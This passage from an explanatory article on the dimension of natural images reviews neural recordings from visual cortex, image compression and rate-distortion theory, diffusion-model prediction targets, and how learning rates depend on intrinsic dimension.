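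One grey level is 0.004, so at this scale every distinct photograph needs its own ball. With Guth and colleagues' entropy of 4.2 bits per pixel, there are at least $10^{5,180}$ balls, and the dimension is about 11,900. The proof requires a dimension well below the number of pixels, 4,096. Denoisers of this kind work on photographs, but the theorem does not explain why under these settings.

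## The dimension of responses in visual cortex

When an animal looks at a photograph, many neurons respond. In a space with one axis per neuron, the response to each image is a point, and the responses to many images form a cloud whose dimension can be estimated like that of the images themselves. If only a few dimensions of natural images mattered to the animal, the cloud could be thin in most directions, with many neurons carrying the same information. The resemblance between sparse features and simple cells doesn't show whether the cloud is thin, because it concerns individual neurons and not how their responses vary together.

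### Ten thousand neurons in mouse cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice. They used calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects fluorescence that brightens when a neuron fires. The mice saw about 2,800 photographs, each twice.

A neuron's response varies between showings of the same image, and ordinary principal component analysis would count this variation as extra dimensions. Stringer and colleagues removed it with cross-validated principal component analysis. They computed the components from the responses to the first showing, then gave every image two scores on each component, one per showing. The average product of the two scores estimates the variance due to the images, because noise that is independent between showings averages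 out. If a component has a variance of 5, of which 4 is noise, ordinary analysis gives 5 and the cross-validated version about 1.

The variance of the $n$-th principal component of the responses fell roughly as $1/n$. The responses still followed this law when the mice saw whitened photographs, which have a flat spectrum, so the law was not simply inherited from ordinary photographs, which have nearly the same spectrum in pixel space.

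### The smoothness bound

Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent with a theorem about smooth codes, meaning codes in which a small change to the image makes only a small change in the response. Drifting gratings that differ only in direction $\theta$ show where the bound comes from. If the population treats all directions alike, the principal components of its responses are sine waves around the circle, for the same reason that those of pixels are gratings. Let the wave with $k$ cycles have variance $\lambda_k$. Turning the grating slightly changes the response at a rate given by the derivative, and differentiating $\sin k\theta$ multiplies its amplitude by $k$. The mean squared rate of change is therefore proportional to

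$$\sum_k k^2\lambda_k,$$

which is finite only if $\lambda_k$ falls faster than $1/k^3$.

With $d$ numbers describing the stimulus instead of one, there are about $k^d$ waves with up to $k$ cycles, so the $n$-th wave has about $n^{1/d}$ cycles and the sum becomes $\sum_n n^{2/d}\lambda_n$. For a power law $\lambda_n = n^{-\alpha}$, this is finite only if

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

Below this limit, arbitrarily small changes in the image dominate the response. For a stimulus set with very many dimensions, the limit is close to 1.

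To test the theorem, Stringer and colleagues used simpler stimuli, including photographs altered so that they varied along only eight or four dimensions.

| Stimuli | Dimension $d$ | Lower limit $1+2/d$ | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | large | about 1 | about 1 |
| Reduced photographs | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Reduced photographs | 4 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Drifting gratings | 1 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

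All the exponents are within the limit, and they rise as the stimuli get simpler. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the code for natural images is about as high-dimensional as it can be while staying smooth. A flatter spectrum would spread information more evenly over the neurons, but the code would no longer be smooth.

The theorem concerns an infinite tail of components, but the researchers fitted the exponent to components 11 to 500. Any finite spectrum satisfies the limit, so the agreement with it depends on the power law continuing beyond the range they measured.

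### A bend in the spectrum

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argue in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that the exponent of 1 results from the estimation method. Cross-validation removes noise from the scores, but the components still come from noisy responses. Noise pulls the leading components away from the directions in which images cause the most variance, so their estimated variance is too low and the spectrum looks too flat. In simulations matched to the mouse recordings, the method underestimated the true exponent.

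Their alternative is to estimate the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, without estimating the individual components. Two showings of the images are enough to estimate these averages without bias, even when there are fewer images than neurons. They then look for a spectrum with these averages. No single power law fitted the mouse data. The best fit had an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten or so components and about 1.2 for the rest.

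Whether this makes the code lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The participation ratio is 1.68 times as high as for a $1/n$ spectrum, because the first ten components are more nearly equal, but the number of components needed for 75 per cent of the variance drops from 902 to 357, because the tail is thinner. Neither figure is small. However, an exponent of 1.2 is not at the limit for stimuli with very many dimensions, so the smoothness theorem would not explain it.

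Even an exponent of exactly 1 would have more than one explanation. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) proves that a large population of neurons can encode stimuli accurately without smooth responses, and derives the same exponent from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency.

### Movies, objects and small samples

Earlier recordings from monkeys gave much lower numbers. Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, showed two monkeys 30-second movies of gratings, natural scenes and white noise while recording 61 neurons in one animal and 81 in the other. They counted the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance in the pixels and in the responses averaged over repeated showings. The pixels needed 24 components for the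 gratings, 64 for the natural movie and 459 for the noise. The responses also needed the fewest components for the gratings and the most for the noise.

The largest count for any combination of movies was 39 dimensions in one monkey and 52 in the other. Both are 64 per cent of the number of recorded neurons, as one would expect if the size of the recording, rather than the cortex, limited the count. Cowley and colleagues make no claim about absolute dimension and rely only on comparisons between stimuli.

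Those comparisons also depend on duration. Within one second, responses to the natural movie had fewer dimensions than responses to the gratings, because consecutive frames of a natural scene are so alike. Over 30 seconds, the movie responses had more. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the time points, the movie responses had more dimensions even within one second.

In *Dimensionality of Object Representations in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) recorded 674 neurons, one at a time, while monkeys looked at 806 photographs of objects on a grey background. The neurons were in an area late in the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Counting the pairs of responses that lie within a small distance of each other gave a dimension of 40. Counting the principal components that were larger than those of randomly shuffled data gave 52.

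The estimated dimension rose with the number of neurons and the number of images, so Lehky and colleagues fitted curves and extrapolated to infinitely many of each. Four versions of the fit gave 80, 87, 97 and 105, with an average of 93. The same procedure gave about 507 for the photographs themselves, shrunk to 60×60 pixels. They suggested that dimension may fall gradually between the retina and inferotemporal cortex.

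Lehky and colleagues fitted only curves that level off, and they acknowledge that their data could not distinguish such a curve from one that rises forever. A power-law spectrum would produce a curve that rises forever. With many images, shuffled data have nearly equal eigenvalues, so their method counts the eigenvalues above the average. If the spectrum falls exactly as $1/n$, this count is 95 for 674 neurons and about 1,020 for 10,000. Their estimate of 93 is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling.

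The effect of sample size on the participation ratio has a simple form. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, if $P$ images and $Q$ neurons are drawn from a much larger pool with true ratio $\gamma$, the measured ratio $\hat\gamma$ is on average given by

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma},$$

provided that all three numbers are large and that images and neurons contribute about equally. The smallest of the three dominates. Suppose the true ratio is 100. A recording of 10,000 neurons and 2,800 images would give 96, while one with 61 neurons and 750 time points, the size of Cowley and colleagues' smaller recording, would give 36. The same cortex would look almost three times simpler in the smaller recording.

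The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products of a neuron or an image with itself. The paper leaves these products out and, to cancel the noise, takes the two factors in each remaining product from different showings of the images. On recordings from mice, macaques and people, the corrected ratio stayed nearly constant as the researchers discarded images or neurons. The participation ratio can therefore be compared between experiments, although it still gives little weight to the long tail of small components.

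### Scale-free spectra in human cortex

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) examined that tail in the largest human study so far, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*. They used functional MRI scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. Functional MRI measures blood flow in blocks of tissue, here 1.8 mm across, so each measurement pools a great many neurons. To separate signal from noise, they found shared directions in two sets of responses to the same images, then measured the covariance along those directions using held-out images.

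The covariance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. Shuffling the image labels reduced the covariance to zero on average. Areas V1 to V4, successive stages of visual processing, had similar spectra. This doesn't fit a steep drop in dimension along the pathway, but the comparison did not include the later area that Lehky and colleagues recorded.

People also share many of these dimensions. For the 766 images everyone had seen, Gauthaman and colleagues rotated one person's responses to match another's and found common signal over about two orders of magnitude. Matching the brains by anatomy alone revealed only about ten shared dimensions. Conventional methods can therefore make the code look low-dimensional by missing signal that is arranged differently across brains.

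Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimension of these responses is ill-defined, because a power law has no natural cutoff and larger datasets keep revealing more components. The participation ratio, by contrast, would be small. Their fitted exponent is about 1.6, and a spectrum that fell exactly as $n^{-1.6}$ would have a ratio of about 4.5, however many components it had. A few dimensions would hold most of the variance, while thousands more carried repeatable information about the images. The exponent depends on the estimator, so it can't be compared directly with the mouse figures. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* applies one estimator to both species and reports a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in each.

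Oddly, a frontal region outside the visual system had a spectrum of similar shape, though about ten times weaker. The power law may therefore reflect how cortex is wired more than natural images.

### Curved sets of responses

All these spectra are linear measures, which can overstate the dimension of a curved set, as they do in visual cortex. Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, applied persistent homology to responses to stimuli at many closely spaced rotation angles and found a circle, which has one intrinsic dimension. Yet *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* reports that finely spaced gratings evoke responses with a power-law spectrum. The curve these responses trace must therefore bend through many directions, like the images of the sliding dot.

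Natural images could in principle produce a similar curved surface with more dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* tested this on the mouse recordings with a nonlinear estimator and found about 150 dimensions, close to the participation ratio. It concludes that the responses fill a high-dimensional linear space rather than lying on a low-dimensional curved surface.

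Abdelaleem, Wood and colleagues, in *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a recording of at least 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex. They split the neurons into random halves and trained networks to compress each half's activity into a few numbers while preserving the information the halves share. About ten were enough, and they attribute the apparent high dimension to linear analysis.

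The two methods measure different things. The information shared by two halves of a neural population can reflect the animal's alertness or movement as well as the image. A flexible network can also pack several weak dimensions into one, as a winding curve can pass near every point of a square. Noise, however, tends to raise estimates based on distances. I would put more weight on 150 as a description of responses to the images, but neither number looks settled.

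### Judgements of picture quality

Visual tasks may require far fewer dimensions than the cortex provides. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) models experiments in which people see a reference image and two altered versions, and choose the version closer to the reference. The model gives each image a noisy position in an $N$-dimensional space and picks the version nearer the reference. The positions come from a linear projection of features in a neural network whose layers resemble successive areas of visual cortex. Raising $N$ until the predictions stop improving shows how many dimensions the choices require.

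About ten dimensions were enough for distortions such as blur and compression, but pictures that differed in content needed roughly ten times as many. On one set of distorted pictures, the model agreed with human choices 68.8 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 73.1 per cent of the time, so ten dimensions capture most but not all of what can be predicted about those choices.

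These figures are specific to the task. Someone comparing two blurred copies of a street scene can ignore nearly everything about the street, since it is the same in both. The model also averages each feature over the whole picture before projecting it, so it retains little information about where things are. Ten numbers can be enough to judge blur even though people also see details such as the leaves on a tree.

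### From responses back to images

The linear dimension of the responses gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the dimension of the images, as the gratings show. The intrinsic dimension of noise-free responses does give a lower bound, because a smooth code cannot produce responses with more intrinsic dimensions than the images, for the same reason that a generator's pictures have no more dimensions than its inputs. If noise-free responses to photographs have 150 intrinsic dimensions, the photographs have at least 150.

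This conflicts with the pixel-based estimates. The mice saw photographs from ImageNet, whose dimension Pope and colleagues estimated at between 26 and 43 using a nearest-neighbour method. The pixel and neural estimates cannot both be right if the code is smooth. The pixel estimates may be too low, as such estimates usually are in high dimensions, or noise may have inflated the neural estimate.

The smoothness bound also implies a minimum dimension for the stimulus set, which must have more than $2/(\alpha-1)$ dimensions. An exponent of 1.04 would imply more than 50, and Pospisil and Pillow's 1.2 would imply more than 10. The minimum is very sensitive to exponents near 1, where a change from 1.04 to 1.02 doubles it to 100. It also assumes that the code is smooth and that the power law never ends.

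Recordings from visual cortex cannot set an upper limit on the dimension of natural images, because neurons in any species discard some of what reaches the eye, and mice also have blurry vision. Two photographs that differ only in the angle of a distant leaf, for example, may evoke the same response. Images can therefore vary along dimensions that the cortex does not register.

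## Why images can be compressed

Image compression also discards detail, but deliberately and in measured amounts. The number of bits a code needs at each level of error is another way to measure the dimension of photographs.

### Keeping the largest coefficients

A row of 256 pixels that is uniformly dark up to some point and uniformly bright after it can be reproduced exactly from at most nine numbers. A Haar wavelet is a pattern that is positive on its left half, equally negative on its right half and zero everywhere else. Haar wavelets come in eight sizes, from the whole row down to two pixels. Together with a constant pattern for the row's mean, they make up 256 patterns, and any row is a weighted sum of them. A wavelet that lies entirely on one side of the jump has a weight of zero, because its two halves cancel. Only one wavelet of each size can straddle the jump, so the row needs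 at most eight wavelets and the mean.

The nine patterns needed for a row change when the jump moves. A code that uses the same patterns for every row can do no better than the leading principal components. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere, eight components leave about 7 per cent of the variance unexplained, and doubling their number only halves that. Choosing patterns for each row works better because the rows lie near many low-dimensional flat sets rather than a single one.

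The same comparison works for a picture with a smooth outline between two flat regions. Each time the wavelets halve in width, the outline crosses about twice as many of them, but their squared coefficients are a quarter as large, so each finer size adds half as much to the squared error as the one before. Keeping the $M$ largest coefficients leaves an error that falls as $1/M$. If we instead keep every wavelet down to a fixed size, it takes four times as many wavelets to halve the error, so the error falls only as $1/\sqrt M$. The error falls at this same slower rate for gratings.

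Patterns that follow the outline approximate the image even better. If $M$ straight segments replace a smooth curve, each segment deviates from it by about $1/M^2$, so the area with the wrong brightness shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$.

| Patterns kept | Squared error falls as | Increase in $M$ that cuts the error to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Same patterns for every picture | $1/\sqrt M$ | 10,000 times |
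| Largest wavelet coefficients of each picture | $1/M$ | 100 times |
| Segments fitted to each outline | $1/M^2$ | 10 times |

Photographs are harder to compress than these idealised pictures, because grass or gravel produces large coefficients almost everywhere. Specifying which 655 of 65,536 coefficients to keep also takes about 5,300 bits, or eight for each coefficient kept.

### One block through JPEG

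*An Improved Upper Bound on the Rate-Distortion Function of Images* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes JPEG as the most popular image format. JPEG first converts the red, green and blue channels, which are strongly correlated, into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Most encoders then halve the resolution of the colour channels in both directions, because people see fine colour detail poorly. JPEG then cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks.

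Suppose an 8×8 block of brightness values contains a vertical edge, with five columns at grey level 65 and three at 185. Its 64 pixels take up 512 bits. JPEG subtracts 128 from every pixel and rewrites the block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns, which resemble the principal components of photographic patches. The brightness does not change vertically, so 56 of the weights are zero. The other eight, from low to high frequency, are −144, −402, 157, 58, −120, 39, 65 and −80.

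JPEG next divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The example table in the standard gives steps of 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51 and 61 for these eight coefficients, which become −9, −37, 16, 4, −5, 1, 1 and −1. The steps are generally larger at high frequencies, where photographs have little power and viewers are less likely to notice errors. Rounding leaves a typical error of 3 grey levels per pixel in this block. It also removes most camera noise. Noise of 2 grey levels would shift each of the 56 zero coefficients by about 2, but their steps are at least 12, so nearly all would still round to zero.

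The encoder then lists the coefficients in a zigzag from low to high frequency, recording the length of each run of zeros and the value that ends it. After the last non-zero value it writes a short end mark. This saves space because the power spectrum falls with frequency, so zeros collect at the end of the list, and because the coefficients are sparse, so there are many zeros before that too. Common combinations of run length and value size get short codes. The first coefficient is proportional to the block's mean, and JPEG stores only its difference from the previous block's, since neighbouring blocks tend to be about equally bright.

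With the example code tables in the standard, the edge block takes a little over 80 bits, while a block of clear sky can take as few as six. JPEG therefore adapts to each block, but it hardly uses the relations between blocks. A long straight edge takes about 80 bits in every block it crosses, although a few numbers would describe the whole edge.

### Code length as a measure of dimension

The rate–distortion function $R(D)$ is the smallest average number of bits with which any code can keep the mean squared error at or below $D$. For a single Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$, it is

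$$R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\qquad (D<\sigma^2),$$

and zero for larger $D$. *Two bits about lossy compression* (2026) sketches the proof. The code must supply at least the entropy of the number minus the entropy of the error, and an error with variance $D$ has the most entropy when it is Gaussian. Each halving of the squared error therefore costs half a bit.

For points on a smooth set of dimension $d$, imagine dividing the set into small cells and storing the number of the cell that contains each point. Halving the squared error means shrinking the cells by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in each of the $d$ directions. This multiplies the number of cells by $2^{d/2}$, so each point costs $d/2$ more bits. At high quality,

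$$R(D)\approx\frac d2\log_2\frac1D+C.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size and shape of the set. In *Rate-Distortion Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, Rezagah, Jalali and colleagues (2016) define this dimension as twice the limit of $R(D)/\log(1/D)$ as $D$ goes to zero. They prove that for stationary processes it equals the information dimension, the rate at which entropy grows with the precision of the measurements.

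One example is a piecewise-constant process. Suppose each pixel in a row of 256 has a 5 per cent chance of starting a new random brightness and otherwise copies the pixel before it. The row contains about 13 separate values, so each halving of the error takes about 6.4 more bits. Encoding the positions of the jumps takes about another 73 bits at any quality, and these bits are part of $C$.

A code that rounds each number separately needs about 0.25 bits more per number than the theoretical minimum, according to *Two bits about lossy compression*. This raises the curve without changing its slope at high quality. Distances between images can also constrain the slope. *Pairwise distortion distribution for compression and quantization* (2026) defines a dimension from how often two random samples fall within a small distance of each other. It proves that this dimension is a lower bound on the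 slope dimension when the error is a power of a distance. The bound applies in the limit of small errors, but neighbouring photographs in real collections are far apart.

Before that limit, the slope depends on the error. Consider again Gaussian images with 4,096 pixels and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_k=1/k$. The best code allows the same squared error $\theta$ in every direction whose variance exceeds $\theta$, and spends no bits on the rest. The dimension that the slope implies is then

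$$-2\,\frac{dR}{d\log_2 D}=\sum_k\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lambda_k}{\theta}\right).$$

The slope is 9 at $\theta=1$, 471 at $\theta=0.01$ and 4,096 at $\theta=0.0001$. These values are somewhat higher than the effective dimensions of the same images at those noise variances. At low quality the slope reflects a few coarse patterns, and at high quality it reflects every direction in which the images vary, including variation from camera noise.

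### How few bits photographs need

The rate–distortion function of photographs is unknown. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) explains that it is difficult to estimate because images have so many dimensions, and that early lower bounds relied on simplified hand-made models. Upper bounds are easier to obtain. Researchers train a variational autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a list of noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The amount of information these numbers carry about the image is a rate that some code could in theory achieve.

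Yang and Mandt (2021), in *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function*, estimated an upper bound on the fewest bits per image that any codec needs, on average, at a given quality. They concluded that the best codecs of the time could improve by at least one decibel at various bit rates, which means cutting the squared error by about a fifth. Duan and colleagues found a bound more than 30 per cent below the bits used by the still-picture mode of VVC, a recent hand-designed video standard, at equal quality on three test sets. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding*, lowered the bound to 35 per cent below VVC on the 24 photographs of the Kodak set. Their best working codec used 24 per cent fewer bits than VVC.

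The true limit is probably lower still, because the bound depends on the network. When Duan and colleagues enlarged their network from 34 million to 187 million parameters, the saving on the Kodak set grew from 9 to 31 per cent. None of these results gives a dimension, because they limit the height of the curve, while dimension depends on its slope, and a lower curve can still be steeper.

### Forty-three dimensions and sixteen thousand numbers

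Many image generators work on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a separate autoencoder converts between the two. These autoencoders keep thousands of numbers per image, far more than the 43 or so dimensions that the nearest-neighbour estimate suggests for ImageNet photographs. The table gives results from *CaTok* (2026) and *LoopVAE* (2026) for 256×256 ImageNet pictures, which have 196,608 pixel values each. Peak signal-to-noise ratio measures squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher is better.

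| Autoencoder | Numbers in the code | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Typical error in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaTok (largest version) | 4,096 | 22.5 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 16,384 | 31.3 | 7 |
| FLUX | 16,384 | 32.8 | 6 |

Larger codes still improve reconstruction. The first FLUX autoencoder keeps 16 numbers for each 8×8 block of pixels and its successor keeps 32, according to *KVAE* (2026). On a collection of everyday scenes, *KVAE-3.0* (2026) reports a reconstruction quality of 29.9 decibels for the first and 31.4 for the second, a 29 per cent cut in squared error. The two also differ in training, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that the smaller code had already captured everything.

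Most of the conflict disappears when the estimates are compared at similar scales. The estimate of 43 applies at the distances between photographs, which are much larger than an error of 6 or 7 grey levels. At noise of 8 grey levels, which is closer to the autoencoders' errors, Guth and colleagues' denoiser gave more than 3,000 dimensions for 64×64 colour images. A 256×256 picture has room for more detail, so a code of several thousand numbers is about what we would expect.

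The number of coordinates also doesn't show how precise each one must be. Guth and colleagues' entropy estimate of 4.2 bits per pixel comes to about 17,200 bits for a 64×64 grey image. If 43 numbers had to specify such an image exactly, each would need about 400 bits, while networks normally store a number in 32 bits or fewer. An autoencoder spreads the information over many imprecise numbers. Its code also has a fixed length, so it must be long enough for a patch of hedge and uses just as many numbers for a patch of blank sky.

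Much shorter codes are enough if the result only has to look plausible. Plausibility is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a recognition network's features for two sets of pictures. Lower is better. *DecQ* (2026) reports FIDs of 0.61 for Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder and 0.69 for RAE, which builds its code from the features of a recognition network. Their signal-to-noise ratios are 26.9 and 19.1 decibels, so RAE's squared error is about six times as large despite the similar FID. *Balancing Image Compression and Generation with Bootstrapped Tokenization* (2026) reports an FID of 0.66 with 64 tokens, each a short list of numbers. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) describes codes of 0.070 bits per pixel, or about 4,600 bits for a 256×256 picture. These sizes are little guide to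 how many ways the original pixels can vary, because a decoder can fill in fur that looks right without the code specifying each hair.

### Predicting the clean image

Some recent image generators use no autoencoder and rely on the manifold hypothesis directly. A diffusion model trains on mixtures of a photograph $x$ and noise $\epsilon$,

$$z=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image). The network can predict the clean image, the noise or the velocity $x-\epsilon$. Given $z$ and $t$, each of these determines the other two, so a perfect network would do equally well with any of them. Since about 2020, most diffusion models have predicted the noise or the velocity.

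Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, argue that it matters whether a real denoising network predicts the clean image or the noise. Clean images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, they reason, so a network of limited width can keep what it needs and discard the rest. Noise fills every dimension, so a network that predicts it has to carry all of it from input to output. They first tested this with two-dimensional data placed in a 512-dimensional space. A network with 256-unit layers generated reasonable samples only when it predicted the clean data.

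The photograph experiments used a transformer that divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of 768 numbers. It was trained on 64×64 pictures with 48 values per patch and on 256×256 pictures with 768 values per patch. The table gives the resulting FIDs beside those from the January 2026 test in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, which used the same two patch sizes for a one-step image generator. That test compared predicting the clean image with predicting the average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to picture.

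| Generator | Network predicts | 48 values per patch | 768 values per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and He | clean image | 3.55 | 8.62 |
| Li and He | noise | 3.63 | 372.38 |
| Li and He | velocity | 3.46 | 96.53 |
| One-step | clean-image-like quantity | 3.80 | 9.56 |
| One-step | average velocity | 3.82 | 164.89 |

Both generators fail on large patches unless they predict the clean image. Li and He then passed each 768-value patch through a narrow layer at the network's input. Layer widths between 32 and 512 improved FID by up to 1.3 points, and even a width of 16 did not cause a collapse. Their method also worked at 1024×1024 pixels, where each patch has 12,288 values, 16 times the width of the network.

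A layer of 16 numbers per patch still passes on 4,096 numbers per image, as many as CaTok's code, and the network gets a new set at each of its about 50 generation steps. The experiment is therefore evidence that patches have a low dimension, at the level of detail that matters for FID, but not that whole images have a dimension of a few dozen.

### Explanations without a manifold

Noise prediction would fail in a narrow network even if the images filled every dimension. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, proved this for any images with finite variance. Write the noisy image as $y=x+\sigma\epsilon$. A noise predictor $f$ recovers the clean image by subtraction, as $y-\sigma f$. If a layer at the input keeps only $r$ of the $d$ directions in $y$, the network has no information about the noise in the other $d-r$. That noise is still in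 $y$, so the subtraction cannot remove it, and the squared error is at least

$$\sigma^2(d-r).$$

A clean-image predictor does not add $y$ back to its output. It can always return the average image, so its error need not exceed the variance of the images, however strong the noise.

Kang and colleagues checked the formula on Li and He's network with an input layer that keeps 128 of 768 directions. At $\sigma=19$, the formula gives a minimum error of 300.833 per pixel value. The trained noise predictor's error was 300.836, and the clean-image predictor's was 0.110. They then added a fixed path that carries the right multiple of the noisy image around the network, so the network only has to output a rescaled clean image. This lowered the FID from 412 to 9.15, compared with 9.13 for clean-image prediction. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* likewise attributes the advantage of clean-image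 prediction to what the output layer has to produce, since simple formulas outside the network can convert one target into another.

In *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, Kim (2026) derives a similar minimum for velocity prediction, assuming that the data lie in a flat subspace. Kim also explains that the problem rarely appeared in earlier generators because most used U-Nets, whose connections carry the noisy input past the narrow layers.

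Changing a transformer's patch size can reverse the ranking of velocity prediction and clean-image prediction, even when the images, and so their dimension, stay the same. In *Training Flow Matching*, Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with three patch sizes on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Velocity prediction had the lower (better) FID with the two smaller sizes, at 12.2 against 19.2 and 30.6 against 35.1. With the largest patches, its FID was 322, against 79 for clean-image prediction.

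Another experiment used artificial 32×32 images, made by adding 4, 8 or 16 fixed gratings with random strengths so that the dimension was known. In the networks with large patches or no patches, the advantage of predicting clean images grew as the dimension fell, as expected from Li and He's argument. The U-Net did better predicting velocity than clean images at every dimension. Low dimension can therefore help a coarse network that predicts clean images, but whether the other targets fail depends mainly on the network.

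What the network has to learn also has more dimensions at weak noise than at strong noise. Kang and colleagues subtracted the best linear estimate of each clean patch from a pretrained denoiser's output, leaving the part that requires a nonlinear network. At strong noise, 6 of the 768 directions contained 95 per cent of this remainder's variance, compared with 416 at weak noise, although the remainder was much smaller overall at weak noise.

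Noise with the same power spectrum as photographs would be a useful control for the manifold explanation. Kang and colleagues' minimum error for noise prediction would be the same for it as for photographs, and the error of clean-image prediction would still be bounded. If clean-image prediction had the same large advantage on this noise, its advantage on photographs would not be evidence of a manifold.

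## Dimension and the number of training examples

The manifold hypothesis is a popular explanation of how neural networks learn to recognise or generate images from at most a few million examples. Statisticians have worked out how the number of examples needed depends on dimension, so we can check whether the dimensions measured for photographs are small enough to explain this.

### The standard rate

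Suppose a program has to learn a function from $n$ noisy examples, such as the probability that a picture shows a dog. It could divide the space of inputs into cells of width $h$ and fit a simple curve to the examples in each cell. If the function has $s$ derivatives, the best fit inside a cell is off by about $h^s$, which favours small cells. In $d$ dimensions, however, a cell contains only about $nh^d$ examples, and the noise in them adds a squared error of about $1/(nh^d)$, which favours large cells. The best compromise makes the two contributions equal, so $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$ and the squared error is about

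$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. The table gives the rate for $s=2$.

| Dimension | Where the number comes from | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after a thousandfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a surface | 2.8 times | 1% |
| 10 | | 11 times | 14% |
| 26 | ImageNet, lowest nearest-neighbour estimate | 180 times | 40% |
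| 43 | ImageNet, highest nearest-neighbour estimate | 3,400 times | 56% |
| 3,000 | denoiser on 64×64 colour images, mild noise | 10²²⁶ times | 99% |
| 150,528 | pixel values in a 224×224 colour image | 10^11,329 times | 99.98% |

More data hardly reduces the error at the ambient dimension. It helps at 43 dimensions, but a program trained on 1,000 images would need 3.4 million to halve its error and about 12 billion to quarter it. A 43-dimensional manifold is therefore not enough to explain how networks learn from the datasets they have. Smoother functions are easier to learn, but a function in 43 dimensions would need more than 21 derivatives for the squared error to fall as $1/\sqrt n$.

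### Replacing ambient by intrinsic dimension

Several theorems show that neural networks can achieve the rate determined by the dimension of the data. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the Minkowski dimension, which is defined by counting the small balls needed to cover a set. If halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about $2^d$, the dimension is $d$. They prove that deep networks reach the rate above with this $d$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The data need not form a manifold, since a fractal also has a Minkowski dimension.

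The rate leaves out constants, which can be large. According to Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, the constant can still depend on the ambient dimension and on the manifold's volume and reach. Their result for data that lie only near a manifold is also much weaker than for data exactly on one. The dimension $d$ in the exponent becomes a multiple of

$$\frac{d_M\ln(D/\delta)}{\delta^2},$$

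where $d_M$ is the manifold's dimension, $D$ the ambient dimension and $\delta$ a distortion between 0 and 1. With $d_M=43$, $D=150{,}528$ and $\delta=0.5$, this is about 2,170. Photographs contain camera noise, so this weaker theorem is the relevant one, and it guarantees almost nothing for them. Networks may do far better than the guarantee. Whether anyone can remove the remaining dependence on the ambient dimension is an open question.

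Even the logarithmic factors matter. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) gives the example of a once-differentiable function in ten dimensions with an error bound of $n^{-1/6}(\log n)^4$. This bound grows with $n$ until $n$ passes ten billion, so it is useless for training sets of ordinary size. The paper reduces the logarithmic factor to $(\log n)^{1/6}$, and the new bound falls from $n=3$ onwards.

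The same paper covers functions that a network can compute in steps. For example, $f=g(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4))$ has four inputs, but each step has only two. The rate depends on the step with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness, so the relevant dimension here is 2. This structure belongs to the task, so it can be present even when the inputs fill all four dimensions. However, Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, warns that gradient descent may not find such a solution efficiently, even when a network can represent it.

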